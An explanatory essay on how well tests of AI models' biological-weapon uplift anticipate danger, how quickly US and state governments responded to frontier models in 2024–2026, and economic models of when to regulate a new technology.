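Anthropic has become less confident in its CB-2 verdicts, though the verdicts look the same. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June system card, it wrote that its decision on Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold.

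Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly in the tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This kind of comparison is quick, but it can repeat a mistake made in judging the earlier model, and it helps little when the new model is very different from the last.

### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

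Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In a test of the model, experts used it for up to 16 hours on one of two stand-in projects, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, which was released seven weeks earlier.

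But no team's report, with Mythos 5.2 or an earlier model, has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so the trial may have understated what the model could do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below CB-2, but asked what score would have put it above the threshold and doubted that this method would catch a step change in advance. The results support his doubt. The time saved nearly doubled between the two models, while feasibility stayed low. If poor judgement is the main thing holding the model back, an improvement in judgement could make its other skills useful all at once.

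SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, calls such a jump a "Bio Mythos" moment and wants the American government to help build the tests needed to anticipate one. Scores on SecureBio's own tests have risen steadily with each generation of models, but the jump in cybersecurity came despite steady scores.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Most of these tests measure advice and planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with the physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant methods.

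The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Participants had five tasks, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

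So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

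Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining the data from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

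The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the cells. The AI group may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of them never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells.

Claude Opus 4 had raised people's scores 2.53-fold in Anthropic's tests. It was also one of the models in the trial, where the models as a group made no clear difference to laboratory work. The tasks differed, but this evaluation gap is reassuring and suggests that the safeguards of May 2025 came early.

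The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It began with Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and participants got GPT-5 only for the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the final session. By December 2026 the tested models were more than 15 months behind the newest ones, long enough for METR's time horizon on software tasks to grow about fivefold at its original rate and more than twentyfold at the faster one. Nobody knows whether models' ability to help in a laboratory has grown as quickly. The trial also tested novices working alone, whereas CB-2 concerns well-funded teams. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

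### Experts were wrong in both directions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

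eWeek reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 33.6%. Models had therefore overtaken the average virologist at least six months before researchers published the comparison.

The typical expert in the survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028, rising fivefold to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI met that condition almost immediately.

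Experts had underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult questions about virology, but they overestimated how much those answers would help beginners in the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists predicted 40% and superforecasters 16%.

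This second group also put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, although o3 had matched the virologists months earlier. The comparison between the groups is rough because they were different people answering slightly different questions. Still, it suggests that a result can seem less alarming once it has happened than it did in advance. After learning how the novices had done, the second group lowered its estimate to 0.2%. It would have raised the estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial had found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

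### How much warning the tests gave

For known weapons, the tests gave companies about a year's notice. OpenAI and Anthropic issued warnings in April and May 2025, and Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that a model had probably reached CB-1. The companies were using safeguards well before then, though not everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's protection.

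The tests provided no such advance notice for open-weight models. By the time the results came out, DeepSeek-R1, a freely available model, had already outscored the average expert on the virology test, with 38.6%. The laboratory trial offers some reassurance that its availability did not give novices a working weapon.

What people try to do with AI models can also reveal danger. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Trials with novices would not have shown how much the models could help such scientists.

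The warning period for novel weapons may have begun in June 2026, when Anthropic found its verdict on CB-2 much less clear. For known weapons, about 11 months passed between the company's first serious doubt and its conclusion that a model had probably crossed the threshold. If the interval is the same for novel weapons, Anthropic would reach that conclusion about CB-2 in spring 2027. This estimate rests on only one earlier case, and a jump in capability like the one in cybersecurity would make the date earlier.

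## How quickly governments respond

If Anthropic concludes in spring 2027 that a model can help a well-funded team design a new weapon, legislators who began work in June 2026, when Anthropic's verdicts first became doubtful, would have had about eleven months to bring a law into force. None of the best-known laws on frontier models has come into force that quickly.

| Law | Proposed | Outcome | Applies from | Time from proposal |
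|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models) | April 2021 | Adopted 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | – |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The European figure is a little unfair, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt mostly with particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament added detailed duties for developers of general-purpose models to its version in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, and those duties took effect some 26 months later. A code of practice explaining how to comply was due in May 2025 but came out in July, three weeks before the duties began. The Act gave the Commission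 no power to enforce the duties until August 2026, and it gave developers until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, because the technical standards were not ready.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024 (GZERO Media, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to switch off models under their direct control. It would also have allowed the attorney general to hold developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

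In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. The objection has some force because compute thresholds become outdated, but the first model to alarm governments came from one of the largest developers, which the bill would almost certainly have covered. Newsom also wrote, in a line that California Compute quotes, that California could not wait for a disaster before protecting the public.

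SB 53 followed a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It took effect 12 months after it was introduced, but its drafters had already fought over SB 1047 and had advice from experts whom Newsom convened after the veto. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, California needed almost 23 months. New York's RAISE Act has similar duties. Both houses passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

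Of the three laws that survived, only the European law lets a regulator order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it took the longest. In the 22 months that RAISE took, the length of tasks that the best models can complete would grow about ninefold at METR's original rate and nearly eightyfold at the faster one.

### The first eight weeks after Mythos Preview

Dean Ball and others who favour waiting could fairly reply that these laws were slow because people disagreed about whether there was a danger. They expected governments to move fast once a danger was visible. The best test of that expectation so far is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

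Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting that month to warn them about the model (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). On 5 May, 28 days after the announcement, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

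White House officials took longer to agree. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but the technology industry and colleagues resisted. President Trump was due to sign a milder, voluntary order in front of technology executives on 21 May. He cancelled the signing a few hours before, telling reporters that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China.

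On 2 June, 56 days after the announcement, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

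All of this was voluntary for AI companies. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Its binding parts applied to the government's own departments, which had 30 days to start strengthening their computer systems and 60 to expand hiring of security specialists. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the programme for that hiring had recruited only 10 people since its launch in December.

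Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the order would change anything in practice, because the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed ways the scheme could fail: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It was also unclear who would pay for some of the work.

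### Export controls

Ten days after the order, the government imposed a mandatory restriction on two AI models. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that limited its use for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm that Friday the company received a directive barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an AP report carried by Broadband Breakfast, called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

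The government acted so fast because it already had the power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the directive most likely rested on a 2018 law on the export of technologies with both civilian and military uses. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one as broad as this.

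The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so it is much harder to judge whether the directive was justified. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws and that rival models could find them too, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. It also said the American government had spent weeks before the launch helping to test those safeguards. If so, officials had early access to the model and still intervened only after it was on sale.

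The controls lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that in late June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the restrictions altogether on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

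| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's new testing agreements | 5 May | 28 | No |
| Executive order | 2 June | 56 | No |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | 66 | Yes |
| OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | 26 June | 80 | Not formally |
| Framework for reviewing models reported complete | 3 August | 118 | Not formally |

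### Rules that nobody outside could read

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and waited 12 days for clearance to release it more widely. OpenAI was free to refuse, but a competitor had just lost its two best products overnight to export controls. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that those controls implicitly threatened every other developer.

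In July, CNBC reported that the administration had also begun deciding which companies and agencies would get early access to new models, a choice developers had previously made. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. That week the White House launched the clearinghouse for software flaws required by the June order, about two weeks after the order's deadline.

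The framework was due on 1 August, and two days later a White House official confirmed that it was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The official would not describe its contents. On 10 September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the government had still not published it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted it released. Large companies had seen the rules, while developers of open-source AI had mostly been left out.

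Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article on the legal and security site Lawfare. He pointed out that outsiders did not know which models the system covered. Ball, who is on the other side of politics, had reached the same view in June.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that research centres already working for the Defense Department assess the tests. These centres have security clearance, so the government would not have to publish anything that might help an attacker, but the assessment would take additional time.

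### What the government had built earlier, and what it had undone

The two fastest steps both built on earlier work. The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. MeriTalk reports that it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. By the time it signed agreements with three more companies, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that its staff could see what the models could do. A government without such a centre could hardly have hired the staff, won the companies' trust and tested a frontier model within 28 days.

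NIST's announcement does not mention Mythos, and the negotiations may have begun before April, so the figure of 28 days could make the government look faster than it was. So could every figure counted from 7 April if officials knew about the model before that date, by which time Anthropic had been testing it for about a month.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump had also revoked an order that the government might have used. President Biden had issued it less than 15 months earlier, in October 2023, and it included reporting duties for the largest models. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in the June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. The government took over 16 months to return to them, and did so only after a frightening model appeared. Preparing early shortens the response time only if the next administration keeps the preparations. A president can revoke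 an executive order in a day, whereas a statute takes longer to pass but is much harder to remove.

### Congress by December 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier models since Mythos Preview appeared. In mid-September, as the House of Representatives was about to break until early November ahead of the midterm elections, a group of Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). One of the executive branch's more ambitious plans, a draft order that would have had frontier developers regulate themselves through a common body, also stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

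By early December there were four main proposals before Congress or in draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the first three:

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Not law |
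| SAFE AI Act | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm that models do to third parties; possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed warning traits; a pause in advanced development | Not law |

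The first three proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. They would give a public, legal basis to roughly what the administration has been doing by letter and request. Anthropic had asked for much the same in June.

Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. If the new Congress passed it in January 2027, which would be extraordinarily fast, those measures would begin in July 2028, almost 27 months after the Mythos announcement. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress, according to a November article in Reason.

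### Two readings of the record

The record can be read as evidence that waiting to regulate worked. An administration that had promised to keep out of the industry's way reversed itself in eight weeks, and within ten it had cut off customers worldwide from two models. It needed neither a new law nor a disaster to act. Waiting also helped it learn which ability to focus on. Its order of 2 June concentrates on hacking, the ability that had actually appeared, and sets up tests for it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory scheme would need just such a benchmark, so the government has laid the groundwork for a mandatory scheme even though it has ruled one out.

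The other reading is that the government was fast only where it could build on earlier work. CAISI's agreements followed a template from 2024, and the export controls probably used a law from 2018. The measures officials had to improvise were voluntary, secret or both. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes interventions in one company after another without clear rules, which leaves developers unsure what to expect. Ball had expected evidence to lead to public rules, but eight months later there are none. Meanwhile, Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about as capable as the one that caused the alarm, and the Commerce Department cannot recall them.

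Both readings get the dates right, and they are compatible because they describe different responses. The American executive can stop an American company from selling a model within days. It took four months to write a framework for doing this regularly, and after eight months the country still has no statute. Waiting is therefore much safer when officials can contain a danger by telling a few companies to stop than when containing it requires legislation, new inspectors or the cooperation of other countries.

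Conditions in 2026 were also unusually good for a fast response. The developer announced the danger itself and kept the model off general sale, so officials did not first have to stop a release. The danger was hacking, which is easy to demonstrate, and banks had an immediate reason to care. Officials would have much less to act on if a company were less open, or if experts could not agree on a biological danger. The government may also act more slowly with other companies than it did with the June directive. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government singled the company out.

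## The cost of regulating too early and too late

A slow government can safely wait if acting late does little damage, but not if a few months' delay could be disastrous. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why the right moment is hard to choose. While a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Writers on technology call this the Collingridge dilemma.

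A technology becomes harder to control as people build their habits and businesses around it, because they then resist changes to it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning. Open-weight models are a more extreme case, because nobody can recall them after release.

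### A simple calculation of the best date

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that a danger from AI will arrive at an unknown date and that a single rule would prevent the harm. Each month that the rule is in force before the danger arrives costs society *c*, for example in lost products and research. Each month that the danger exists without the rule costs *h*. Postponing the rule by a month saves *c* if the danger has not arrived by then and costs *h* if it has. At the best date these two expected amounts are equal:

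*h* × *P* = *c* × (1 − *P*), so *P* = *c* / (*c* + *h*)

Here *P* is the chance that the danger has already arrived when the rule takes effect. If each month of regulating too late does nine times as much harm as each month of regulating too early, *P* is 10%, so the rule should be in force by the time there is a one in ten chance that the danger has arrived.

To turn this into a date, suppose that the danger is equally likely to arrive in any month if it has not arrived already, and that the average wait is 60 months. The chance that it has arrived after *t* months is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60). If the rule takes 18 months to make, the results are:

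| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | *P* | Best date for the rule | When to start work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | In 42 months | In 24 months |
| 3 times | 25% | In 17 months | Now |
| 9 times | 10% | In 6 months | 12 months ago |
| 99 times | 1% | In under a month | 17 months ago |

Two people can therefore agree about when the danger will probably arrive and still disagree by three years about when the rule should begin. Anyone who thinks that each month the rule is late does at least three times as much harm as each month it is early should want work on it to start immediately, even though the danger is on average five years away.

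The harm from regulating a month too early depends on the rule, so the same person can reasonably want a register of frontier models now and a halt to development much later. Some of the harm may also come before the rule exists. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended, apparently because companies were unsure what the law would be.

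### What changes if the government can watch for the danger

So far we have assumed that the government chooses a date in advance and keeps to it whatever happens. A real government would watch for signs of danger. If the warning time is shorter than the response time, a government that waits for a sign will regulate too late by the difference, which we call the gap.

Suppose that the sign is equally likely to appear in any month, that the average wait for it is 60 months, and that the government notices it at once. Starting work now is better than waiting for the sign only if

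*h* / *c* > 1 / (e^(gap/60) − 1)

| Gap between response time and warning time | How many times worse a late month must be to justify starting now |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 29.5 |
| 6 months | 9.5 |
| 12 months | 4.5 |
| 18 months | 2.9 |
| 24 months | 2.0 |

If a rule takes 18 months to put in place and nothing warns of the danger before it arrives, waiting leaves a gap of 18 months without the rule. Starting now is then better than waiting only if a month of regulating too late does at least 2.9 times as much harm as a month of regulating too early. If tests gave a year's warning, the gap would shrink to six months and the required ratio would rise to 9.5. Better tests and faster procedures therefore make waiting safer, so people on both sides have a reason to support them.

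If a month of regulating too early is as bad as a month of regulating too late, watching for the danger can work much better than setting a date in advance. A government that does nothing until the danger appears, and then takes 18 months to regulate, has 18 late months. With the best fixed date, 42 months away, it would have an average of about 30 early months and 12 late ones.

An early rule may also address the wrong danger. If it has only an even chance of addressing the right one, and otherwise does nothing, the ratio needed to justify starting now doubles, from 2.9 to 5.7 with an 18-month gap. Amodei, who cites the Collingridge dilemma, gave this risk as a reason for not seeking binding rules in 2023 and 2024.

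The weakest assumption is that each month of delay does the same amount of harm. That might be roughly right for a steady stream of cyberattacks, but a single catastrophe could do most of its damage at once, and passing the rule a month later would not undo it.

### When people cannot undo the harm, or the rule

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher restated the problem in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A landowner must decide whether to develop a piece of land now, which can't be undone, or preserve it and decide again later. By then, the owner will know how much the land is worth developed and how much preserved.

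Suppose that developing the land will eventually prove to be worth either 20 more than preserving it or 10 less, with equal chances. The average is a gain of 5, so an owner who looked only at the average would build. An owner who waits will build only if the news is good, which gives an average gain of 10. Waiting is therefore worth 5 more, and building now makes sense only if it earns more than that in the meantime. In general,

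value of waiting = average result of choosing after learning − result of the choice that looks best on average now

Fisher shows that this value is never negative. It is zero if the owner will learn nothing useful, or if somebody else builds on the land first.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so even one that expects publication to do more good than harm may have a reason to wait for better tests. That reason largely disappears if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model.

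The same argument can favour delaying regulation. Fisher shows that the land problem is mathematically equivalent to a company's decision whether to build a factory, and a rule that forces companies to spend money they cannot recover is also an irreversible investment. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a government can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year by imposing a one-off cost of $2 billion. Each ton causes $20 of damage a year while it stays in the environment. In ten years, that figure will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal chances.

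In an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, adopting the policy now is worth $0.5 billion more than doing nothing. Waiting ten years is worth another $87 million, because there is an even chance that the government will never need to spend the $2 billion. But if the pollution breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, more of the damage is irreversible, and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

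Pindyck also finds that more uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. If the future damage will be either zero or $40, the average is still $20, but waiting is now better than acting at once by $506 million. The government would adopt the policy later anyway if the damage proved high, and waiting lets it avoid a policy it would have regretted if the damage proved to be zero. Uncertainty about how dangerous AI will be is therefore not enough to justify an expensive rule today.

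However, the government in Pindyck's model always gets to make the second decision. Bengio, Yudkowsky and others fear a disaster after which nobody could respond, which would remove the benefit of waiting. The case for acting early to prevent such a disaster depends on how likely it is to happen during the wait, not on uncertainty alone. The case for waiting is weaker if legislators can repeal a rule and companies can recover some of their costs, because acting early is then easier to reverse.

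Economic theory therefore gives no general support to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not put off preventing serious harm merely because the science is uncertain. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) identifies conditions under which the principle is efficient. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich write that the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis", because other effects complicate it. For instance, people who expect science to improve may also expect to cope better with damage later, which is a reason to accept more risk now. The 2003 paper also explains why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

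### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman, who first circulated their work in July 2023, apply this kind of reasoning to technologies such as AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes a future disaster less likely.

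In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, and if it will, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. The damage is between one and five times what the affected sector produces, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch away from it. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm, and to speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

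In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster progress in a technology justifies slower adoption when the possible damage is large. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress also means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the benefits, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

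They also find that companies will adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, but officials would need to know a lot about every sector. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free to use it.

The dates deserve little weight, because Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the numbers are. They study how widely businesses use a technology, not how capable developers make it, so we can infer little from their result about criminals' use of AI.

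The result depends even more on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans instead assumes that the rate depends on how widely AI is used. If people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using AI when something goes wrong.

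The record in AI partly supports each assumption. People found out how well GPT-3 could reason only after its broad release, but Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do from its own tests. Governments can learn much of what they need to know about hacking and weapons from controlled tests, without a broad release.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. They assume that a company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. They also assume that nobody can scale the technology back once the company has expanded it. They show that the regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how far the company may expand the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

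The cap works even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. A company that goes more slowly than the cap allows doesn't harm society, because the public would also want to hold back if even a risk-taking company sees a reason to. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, under their assumptions, the cap is the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

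This gives some theoretical support to the limits that Amodei and OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, but it does not settle how fast is too fast. A cap also requires a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and stop anyone from exceeding the limit. Perplexity is a doubtful measure of scale, and a cap on one company would not bind a competitor abroad.

### The six-month pause proposed in 2023

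In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Developers did not agree to the pause. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the letter and note that one argument for slowing down was that it would allow time to identify the dangers and write suitable rules.

Six months would not have been long enough to write most of those rules. California's SB 53, the fastest of the main laws on frontier models, took 12 months. Waiting alone would not have taught people much either. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, six months without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one from 20% to 19.6%.

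If the pause had delayed every later model by six months, Anthropic would have announced Mythos Preview in October 2026 instead of April, and Moonshot would publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in May 2027. Defenders would have had six more months to fix software, which would have helped only if they had used the time. The real delay would probably have been shorter, because researchers could have kept developing new methods during the pause and applied them afterwards.

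Some people who want AI companies to be able to slow down think 2023 was too early for a pause. They argue that a pause then would have deprived researchers of useful chances to study AI while hardly reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Amodei agrees that 2023 was too early. Others reply that a short pause would have been worth having mainly because it would have made later pauses easier. There is no direct evidence for this, since the pause never happened, but the argument is reasonable because companies and governments would have had to work out how to check that everyone had stopped.

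A six-month pause that starts before AI becomes dangerous delays the danger by up to six months, however early it starts. The best time to pause therefore depends on how much people can do with the extra months and whether they are still able to stop. By 2026 researchers had better tests and models more worth studying, and officials knew that hacking was an urgent problem. But a pause would also have meant persuading a larger number of capable developers, including Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, since a pause in 2023 would have involved fewer companies but achieved less.

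The people who signed the letter may have been reasonable even though no catastrophe has happened since 2023. Forecasters had just underestimated language models badly, and nobody could be sure what the next one would do. But the signers asked for an expensive measure with a fixed end date before anyone had a detailed plan for using the time. A smaller commitment to build tests and train inspectors would have been cheaper and still useful in 2026.

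### Technologies that governments regulated late

Pollution from cars and power stations is a well-documented example of late regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to cut their emissions. The delay was only partly due to ignorance. Even when people understand a risk, the industries involved dispute its size and the cost of reducing it, and supporters of regulation often fail in their first one or two attempts.

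Many people died because of the delay. The article cites estimates that air pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls became tighter. If the controls caused the whole fall, introducing them a month sooner would have saved nearly 900 lives. In the calculation above, *h* stands for this kind of steady loss. The late rules still did a lot of good because officials could reduce the remaining pollution. The article adds that late regulation succeeds only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

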